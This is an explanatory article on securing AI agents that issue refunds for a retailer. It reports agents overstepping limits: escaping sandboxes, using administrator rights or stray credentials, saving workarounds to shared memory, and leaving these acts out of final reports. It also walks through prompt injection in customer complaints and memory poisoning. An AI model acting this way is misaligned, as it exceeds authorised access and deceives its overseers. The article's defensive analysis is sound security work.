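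Token exchange can extend a theft if the token server gives every new token a full lifetime. A thief with one minute left on a 10-minute token could exchange it for a new one that lasts another ten minutes. The server should therefore never set a new token to expire after the task was due to end.

A live session has the same effect as a refresh token, because the harness gets fresh tokens for every request an intruder types. An intruder who takes over an eight-hour session at a random moment has four hours left on average. Ending sessions sooner would shorten that time, but employees would have to log in more often.

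Shorter-lived tokens also make the company more dependent on its token server. An agent that runs all month needs 4,320 ten-minute tokens instead of one, and it stops working if the server is down for much longer than ten minutes. This trade-off is usually reasonable for access to payments.

### Stopping the agent and cancelling its tokens

If staff notice the $450 refunds at 15:02 and shut the agent down, its token still works until 15:10 for anyone who has a copy. OpenAI advises companies to treat stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, because a stopped task can leave valid tokens behind, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work that has already begun.

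Context.ai's shutdown of its compromised systems, for example, did not cancel the copied token that opened the way into Vercel.

Cancelling the employee's original token may not be enough either. Under the token exchange standard, the original and new tokens have no lasting connection, so cancelling the original does not cancel the new one unless the company's software adds that step. Hardt's draft includes a procedure for cascading revocation, in which cancelling a token also cancels the tokens derived from it.

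Whether a cancelled token stops working at once depends on how the gateway checks it. The gateway can verify the token server's signature itself, which is fast but does not detect cancellation. It can instead query the token server on every call, which adds a delay and means that refunds fail whenever the token server is down. The retailer's stolen token works for another eight minutes with the first method, while the second stops it at the next call.

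In a third arrangement, the token server notifies other systems when something changes. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for messages such as "session revoked" or "token replay suspected". A system that receives one must stop relying on its saved decisions and tokens without undue delay. The gateway can then check signatures itself on ordinary calls and still be notified quickly of a theft.

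For the retailer, a full response to a stolen session would involve these steps:

1. End all the employee's sessions and block new logins until staff have confirmed the employee's identity.
2. Cancel the refresh tokens and stop issuing new access tokens in the employee's name.
3. Cancel the access tokens already in use, at the gateway and at every other system that accepts them.
4. Stop the tasks that are running, and delete any scheduled tasks the intruder created.
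5. Replace the gateway's payment credential if the intruder could have reached it.
6. List everything done in the employee's name since the theft, and hold any refunds that have not gone out.

OpenAI recommends revoking only as much access as it takes to contain the problem, so that other work can continue. This is easier when each task has its own token. If all the retailer's agents share one payment key, replacing it interrupts every refund, so staff may hesitate to do it.

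The retailer can test these steps by cancelling a test agent's tokens, repeatedly trying them at each system, and recording how long each token continues to work there.

Revocation starts only after somebody notices the theft. At Drift, revocation came two days after the intruder had finished exporting data. Okta had restricted access to known network addresses, which blocked the same intruder without anyone having to act. This is one of the few measures here documented to have worked against a real theft, and the retailer could apply it to its gateway and payment credential immediately.

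### A fresh login on a separate device

For a sensitive action, the gateway can ask the employee to prove their identity again instead of relying on the existing session. If an intruder requests a $450 refund to a new card, the employee's phone displays the order, the amount and the card. The refund goes ahead only if the employee confirms it on the phone, which an intruder who has only the browser session can't do.

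Kasselman and colleagues suggest a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, in which the agent's software asks the login server to contact the user, for example through an authenticator app. The user's answer goes to the login server, so the agent never handles the user's credentials. They acknowledge that the standard covers requests the software makes at the start, and does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task. Companies currently have to work out how to handle those confirmations themselves.

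An intruder could trick an employee into reading out a code, so Kasselman and colleagues recommend phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys, which use a key stored on the person's device and work only with the genuine website. The device that confirms refunds also has to be separate from the one the employee uses for the agent, because an intruder who controls a phone used for both can use the agent and confirm the refunds.

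Too many prompts would lead employees to confirm without reading, so the retailer should reserve them for actions a thief would want, such as sending money to a new card, exporting customer records or approving a refund above $500. An employee who is waiting for a prompt might also confirm the thief's request by mistake. Showing the details of the request on the phone reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

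A fresh login can't replace approval by a second person, because it doesn't show that the employee is entitled to the money. It also doesn't protect the gateway's payment credential, because a program can't complete a fresh login when nobody is present.

### Noticing unusual use

If a sender-constrained token arrives without a valid proof, or with a proof the gateway has already seen, someone may have copied the token. A faulty program can also cause this, but ordinary work should not. The gateway can refuse the call, cancel the token and alert staff.

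Behaviour is harder to judge. An employee who refunds four customers to new cards in one afternoon may be an intruder or may be handling a batch of expired cards. Suppose a detector correctly flags three of an intruder's four refunds but also flags 1% of the retailer's 2,000 ordinary writes a day. If an intrusion happens once a year:

False alarms: 2,000 × 0.01 × 365 = 7,300 a year

True alarms: 3 a year

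Only about one alarm in 2,400 would be real, and staff would soon stop investigating them carefully. The detector would be more useful if it triggered a fresh login. Twenty employees a day would then spend a few seconds on their phones, and the intruder would fail to confirm any of the three flagged refunds.

Silverlock argues that monitoring designed for people may react too slowly to agents, because an agent can read a table and send it elsewhere before the monitor finishes sampling the traffic. Checks on sensitive actions, such as payments, therefore need to run before the action, and later analysis can supplement them.

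Records still matter after a theft. Kasselman and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs that contain at least the agent, the person it acted for, the system, the action, the decision and the time. Silverlock wants to be able to query the log directly for what a given agent did and for what anyone has done on behalf of a given person. For the stolen session, the second query returns the list of refunds to investigate. The log lists the intruder's refunds under the employee's name, so the employee has to identify which ones are their own.

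### Which measure helps against which theft

The table assumes that the intruder has only the stolen item and that the payment system supports any measure that involves its own tokens.

| Measure | Requester's session | Agent's credential | Approver's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow token for one task | Little help, because the intruder can start a new task | Limits the theft to one system and a few operations | Little help |
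| Sender-constrained token (DPoP) | No help, because the browser's cookie is not tied to the key | Stops use without the private key | No help |
| Short lifetime | Helps only if the session itself is short | Leaves about five minutes for a 10-minute token | Helps only if the session itself is short |
| Credential broker | No help | Keeps lasting keys out of files and logs | No help |
| Known network addresses only | Stops use from elsewhere | Stops use from elsewhere | Stops use from elsewhere |
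| Revocation | Ends the theft once staff notice | Ends the theft once every system learns of it | Ends the theft once staff notice |
| Fresh login on a separate device | Stops the actions it covers | Stops the actions it covers at the gateway, but not direct calls to the payment system | Stops false approvals |

The payment credential deserves the most technical protection, because an intruder who has it can bypass the gateway. The retailer can make it limited in scope, short-lived and sender-constrained only if the payment company supports this. If the company offers only a permanent API key, the retailer can only restrict which network addresses can use the key, store it in a broker and replace it regularly.

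### An intruder on the victim's own device

All these measures rely on some difference between the rightful user and the thief, such as the thief lacking a key or the user's phone, or connecting from an unfamiliar address. Most of those differences disappear when an intruder operates the employee's unlocked computer, in person or through malware. The browser has the real session, and the requests come from the usual address. The harness signs valid proofs and gets new tokens as the old ones expire.

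Fett and colleagues say the same about their own standard, which no longer guarantees security once an attacker can run code inside the client. In one attack they describe, malicious code in a web application can quietly start a new login and tie the resulting tokens to the attacker's own key. The attacker can then use those tokens from another computer after the victim has gone offline. Staff who clean the infected machine therefore also have to cancel every token issued while the intruder had access.

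Requiring a fresh login on a separate phone still stops an intruder from taking the actions that need it, unless the intruder also controls the phone. The retailer could also lock idle computers quickly and refuse sessions from machines without current security software. For an ordinary refund that needs no second device, the only remaining protection is rules that apply to everyone, such as refunding only the card that paid for the order.

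## Failures that fall outside the three sources

Suppose a customer's complaint about a broken kettle contains a sentence telling the retailer's agent to refund $480 to a new card. An employee asks the agent to deal with the complaint, and the agent requests that refund. The customer chose the payment, even though the employee is honest, the session is genuine and the agent copied the amount and card correctly.

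This is prompt injection. It could count as an agent error, since a better model might have ignored the sentence. But an accidental error affects orders more or less at random, while the customer can look for a request that passes the retailer's checks. Suppose a check catches three quarters of wrong refunds, and the customer sends eight complaints that each have an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

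1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90%

The customer can then reuse the wording that worked.

### What limits an injected instruction

The weakness comes from how models receive text. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a 2026 report by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. A model receives the company's instructions, the employee's request and the customer's complaint as a single stream, with no reliable way to mark which parts are commands and which are data.

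The gateway can still limit the result, because its checks do not depend on why the model wrote the call.

| Check | Effect on the injected $480 refund |
|---|---|
| Login, role and sender-constrained token | Passes, because the employee and the agent are genuine |
| $500 limit | Passes |
| Refund is no more than the customer paid | Stops it, because the kettle cost $120.00 |
| Refund goes to the card that paid | Stops it |
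| Each value has a known source | Passes if the complaint counts as a source |
| Employee confirms the details on the gateway's screen | Stops it if the employee reads the screen |

The source check is useful only if the gateway records who can write to each source. For example, any customer can put a number in a complaint, but only the retailer's systems record what the customer paid.

If the customer asks for only $120.00 on the original card, every check in the table passes. The employee then has to judge whether the kettle is broken, as with any other complaint.

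These checks limit payments but not disclosure. A planted instruction could make the agent include another customer's address in its reply. An agent is vulnerable to such leaks if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, a combination the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Help Net Security reports that Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent work without human approval only if it has at most two of these properties.

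The retailer's agent has all three, because it reads order records and complaints and sends replies. An employee could approve each reply, or the retailer could give the agent less private data. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend filtering records by the user's permissions before the model receives them. Support staff are allowed to look up any customer, so the retailer would need a tighter filter that returns only the records of the customer on the ticket.

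### The Trust Ratchet

The Agent Access Model's removal of permissions during a task also limits what a planted instruction can do. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet, because permissions can only narrow until the task ends. Its main purpose is to prevent data theft. In terms of the earlier formula for effective authority:

```
E(0)   = R ∩ G ∩ T
E(n+1) = E(n) − X(event)

X(event) = permissions that the company's policy removes
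           after an event, such as reading a customer record
```

Each step only subtracts, so nothing the model reads or writes can restore a permission.

The order of events matters, because an agent could send data out in the moment between reading it and losing the permission to send it:

1. The agent asks for a protected record. The harness fetches it but withholds it from the model.
2. The harness stops work that relies on the old permissions, and the network controls close the affected connections.
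3. Every component that enforces the limits confirms that it is using the new ones.
4. The harness releases the record to the model. If any confirmation is missing, the harness keeps the record back.

In Silverlock's accounting example, the agent has lost access to the payment processor's support desk by the time it reads the company's ledgers. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks it, and the network controls would also block a direct connection. The agent can still send the finance team its summary, which has no free text that could carry account details.

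Even an approver cannot restore a permission during the task. If someone authorises a new task instead, protected data passed to it normally keeps its restrictions.

The ratchet does not prevent leaks through an approved destination that an intruder controls, an output format that allows too much, or a route that the harness and network controls do not cover. Silverlock also predicts that broad rules will block some harmless work.

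Refunds are a harder case because the agent has to read the customer's complaint before issuing one. If reading the complaint removed the agent's permission to issue refunds, it could never do this job. Reading the complaint could instead limit the agent to a single refund on that customer's order, paid to the card used for the purchase.

### Agents that leave their task

Agents sometimes exceed their task after an ordinary fault blocks them, without any planted instruction. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing a dataset from a website, and simulated faults including missing files, refused permissions and nonexistent web pages. They call unsafe behaviour that follows such a fault an "accidental meltdown" when no attacker is involved.

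Of 2,000 runs with a fault, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one action of medium or high severity. These actions included searching unrelated files, getting around access restrictions and contacting people without permission. In 406 successful runs without a fault, the same grading method found one action of medium severity and none of high severity. Agents omitted about half of the medium- and high-severity actions from their final reports.

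One agent lacked permission to read a file. It searched the computer, found it had administrator rights, and used them to expose the protected value along with an unrelated API key. Another agent got around a network block and saved the method in a memory that later agents would read. It mentioned the workaround in its final report but not the saved instructions.

Both agents knew what the user wanted but used means that nobody had authorised. PocketOS's agent did the same when it used a token from an unrelated file. Checking the values in a call, such as the order number, does not address this, because they may all be correct.

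Every one of those runs contained a fault, so the 64.9% figure is not a failure rate for ordinary work. Several of the agents also had full access to files and commands, and the main model was GPT-5, which is well behind OpenAI's current models. A language model graded the runs. Its labels matched human experts' labels for 96.5% of a sample of behaviours, but a second model agreed with it only 82% of the time on whether a run contained a meltdown.

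Anthropic's more recent test put Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results for more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
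|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The result for Mythos 5.2 is relevant to many companies because, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the widely available Fable 5.2 uses the same underlying model.

The 3.1% rate probably overstates how often the model would do this at work, because ordinary tasks usually have a legitimate solution. But it is still about 56 in every 1,800 scenarios, too many for a company to rely on the model alone to avoid this behaviour. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

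Monitoring gives a much lower figure. In an earlier report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model overstepped in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model responses), and that it did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. That rate could still mean almost 100 cases per million completions.

It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, five of the 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour became more common in newer and larger OpenAI models, and more reasoning effort did not reduce meltdowns. Anthropic's figures fell sharply between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. Both trends may be real, since the tests used different models and situations. A more capable model can find more ways around an obstacle, but training can make it less likely to use them.

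If the retailer's refund tool returns an error because an order is too old, the agent might look for the payment password or try to issue store credit instead. The gateway should refuse any action that the task does not name, a rule known as default-deny. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson consider default-deny the most critical design pattern for agent security.

The harness could also stop an agent that takes far more steps than a task normally needs, since runs with meltdowns were longer on average. In a preliminary analysis by Jha and colleagues, this prevented meltdowns only when it also greatly reduced the number of completed tasks. The retailer could instead have the harness hand the task back to the employee when the refund tool returns an error that retrying won't fix.

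### When the governance layer fails

All of these checks work only if the agent's actions pass through the gateway. Kodathala's agents bypassed their gateway by using built-in tools. OpenAI warns that a command line with unrestricted network access can similarly bypass higher-level controls. Silverlock therefore has the harness and the network enforce limits separately, so that one keeps working if the other fails. Both still depend on the same policy, so they should refuse requests if they cannot read it.

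Attackers can also exploit the rules themselves. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor let an attacker alter the agent's environment so that commands on its approved list did something else. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking for approval. Help Net Security reports that a flaw in OpenAI's Codex CLI let the agent's output change the boundary of its sandbox.

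The software that a governance layer depends on is another weak point. In March 2026, an attacker published altered versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent tools use to contact language models. They were available for three hours, and users downloaded them nearly 47,000 times. If the retailer's gateway had installed a similar update automatically, the attacker could have taken the payment credential.

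Reviewing a tool once does not protect against later changes to it. An MCP server called postmark-mcp had fifteen harmless versions before an update added code that copied data out. OpenAI advises companies to block capabilities added by an update until the tool's owner has reviewed them.

An administrator who can edit the policy has more power than any approver. An intruder using the administrator's session could raise the $500 limit to $50,000 or add a new approver, and harmful requests would then pass the gateway's checks. The retailer should require a second person to approve policy changes and store the log where the administrator can't edit it. A separate limit at the payment company, under a different login, would still apply if someone changed the gateway's policy.

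Someone without an administrator's password may also be able to influence the policy. Silverlock's design uses past activity to propose wider permissions when tasks repeatedly fail because a permission is missing. An attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine. A policy owner must therefore approve each proposal, and approved changes apply only to future tasks.

A permissive policy can also allow harm without any tampering, as He and Yu found when their gateway applied one correctly. The retailer can look for such gaps by testing the policy, after every change, against a list of requests that should never pass, such as a $480 refund on a $120 order.

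The hardest gaps to find involve several actions that are harmless individually. Suppose the retailer's agent may update contact details and send gift cards worth up to $100:

change the customer's email address → allowed

send a $100 gift card to the customer's email address → allowed

Together, these actions send $100 to whoever supplied the new address. Tallam explains that conventional policy engines, the programs that decide whether to allow a request, miss such sequences because they check each request with no record of earlier ones. Tallam's design tracks what has happened in the session, so an earlier action can rule out a later one.

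For gift cards, the rule would have to apply across sessions, or the attacker could change the address today and request the card tomorrow. The retailer could refuse to send gift cards to any address changed in the past week. Someone still has to recognise the dangerous combination in advance. Tallam tested the core of the policy engine but left testing the full system with a live agent for later work.

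### What broader threat models add

OpenAI's guide lists eight classes of attack and failure for companies to test. Some of them correspond roughly to one of the three sources.

| OpenAI's class | Closest source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | An outsider can choose the agent's action |
| Tool misuse and excessive agency | Agent errors | Approved capabilities can combine into an unintended effect |
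| Identity and delegation abuse | Stolen sessions and tokens | Authority can be excessive without being stolen |
| Supply-chain compromise | None | A trusted tool can change or become unsafe |
| Context and memory poisoning | None | Harmful influence can last across tasks and users |
| Sensitive-data disclosure | Stolen sessions and tokens, in part | Reading data can cause harm even if the agent changes nothing |
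| Runaway or cascading execution | Agent errors, in part | Repeated actions can disrupt services or run up costs |
| Control and audit tampering | None | An attacker can weaken the safeguards or the evidence |

Memory poisoning is one failure the short model misses. A complaint could contain an instruction for the retailer's agent to remember that a certain customer never has to return goods. If the agent saves this, it could affect a refund that another employee requests weeks later, when nobody is looking at the complaint. To limit this, Silverlock's design checks restored memory before a task begins. If the check can't classify the contents, the task starts with restricted permissions or does not start.

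None of OpenAI's eight classes specifically describes a requester who approves their own request. The guide recommends independent approval for sensitive actions, but a team that tested only the listed classes could overlook self-authorisation.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten categories, most with an example incident. Many overlap with OpenAI's, but the list has separate categories for unexpected code execution, forged messages between agents, and convincing explanations that lead people to approve harmful actions. Forged messages would matter to the retailer if a support agent passed refund requests to a payments agent, which would need proof of who had sent each one.

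How a company classifies an incident can affect its response. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the Replit deletion under "rogue agents", a category that covers misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. When Wang and colleagues recreated the incident, removing the database shared by tests and production prevented the loss. A company that saw only a rogue agent might change models and keep the shared database.

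The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity, starts from a different problem. In its draft, Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, assume that the system works as designed and consider whether the agent's authority is still justified when it acts. They describe five ways for this to go wrong:

- The authority is too broad, or grows as one agent passes work to another.
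- No reliable record links the action to the person who authorised it.
- The system checks authority when a session starts but not when the agent acts.
- The system treats a valid login as proof that the authority still holds.
- The agent follows the instruction but not what the person meant.

The main failure that Bucci and colleagues add is "ghost execution", in which an agent keeps acting after its task should have ended. Suppose the retailer starts an agent to refund customers who bought kettles from a faulty batch, and the recall ends on Friday. If the harness keeps renewing the agent's credential, the agent may still be issuing refunds on Monday. The requester had the right to start the task, nobody stole a session or token, and each refund matches the original instruction. A short-lived token does not prevent this if the harness can renew it indefinitely, so the task needs its own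 end date or a fixed list of orders.

One proposal is for systems to consider whether the person behind a task can still change or stop it. The proposal calls this "subject agency state" and describes five levels, from normal to permanently incapacitated. An employee in hospital might be unable to stop a scheduled refund task even though their account and permissions remain valid.

Bucci and colleagues propose estimating a person's state from signals such as responsiveness and usual behaviour, but acknowledge that it is unclear who should have the authority to make that judgement. A company can avoid most of the difficulty by naming a deputy for each long-running task and requiring someone to renew the task regularly. This is harder for an individual whose agent manages household finances, because they may have no obvious deputy.

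### Short and long threat models

The strongest reason to keep the model short is to focus attention on common harms. Wang and colleagues attributed only two of their 72 harmful incidents to prompt injection. OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that relatively few incidents have been recorded. A retailer with one security engineer would probably prevent more harm by separating its test and production databases than by studying forged messages between agents.

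Some attacks may never be recorded as attacks. An injected instruction that copies customer data may leave only a log entry for a read that the policy allowed. Still, evidence of attacks is growing. OWASP's 2025 review of agent security described plausible threats, while the 2026 edition cites known vulnerabilities, vendors' warnings or breach reports for nearly every category, according to Help Net Security.

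Those reports establish that the attacks are possible, but they don't show how many companies have suffered losses. OWASP also connects prompt injection with six of its ten agent categories, which means that injection can lead to many kinds of harm, not that it causes 60% of incidents. OWASP (2026) says its latest list for language-model applications draws on research from thousands of real incidents. That is a broader basis than Wang and colleagues' collection, but it does not by itself give a rate for each cause.

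Counting incidents also ignores their size. With invented figures for the retailer:

Wrong refunds: 300 a year × $120 = $36,000 a year

Theft of the customer database: 2% chance a year × $3,000,000 = $60,000 a year

The theft would probably never appear in the retailer's own records before it happened, yet its expected cost is higher.

In practice, the two approaches require much of the same work. OWASP points out in its review that no attacker caused the Replit deletion, but an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions. Tightening those permissions therefore helps against both. It does much less against an altered software package, a poisoned memory or an intruder in the administrator's session, so a company that uses the short model has to check for those separately.
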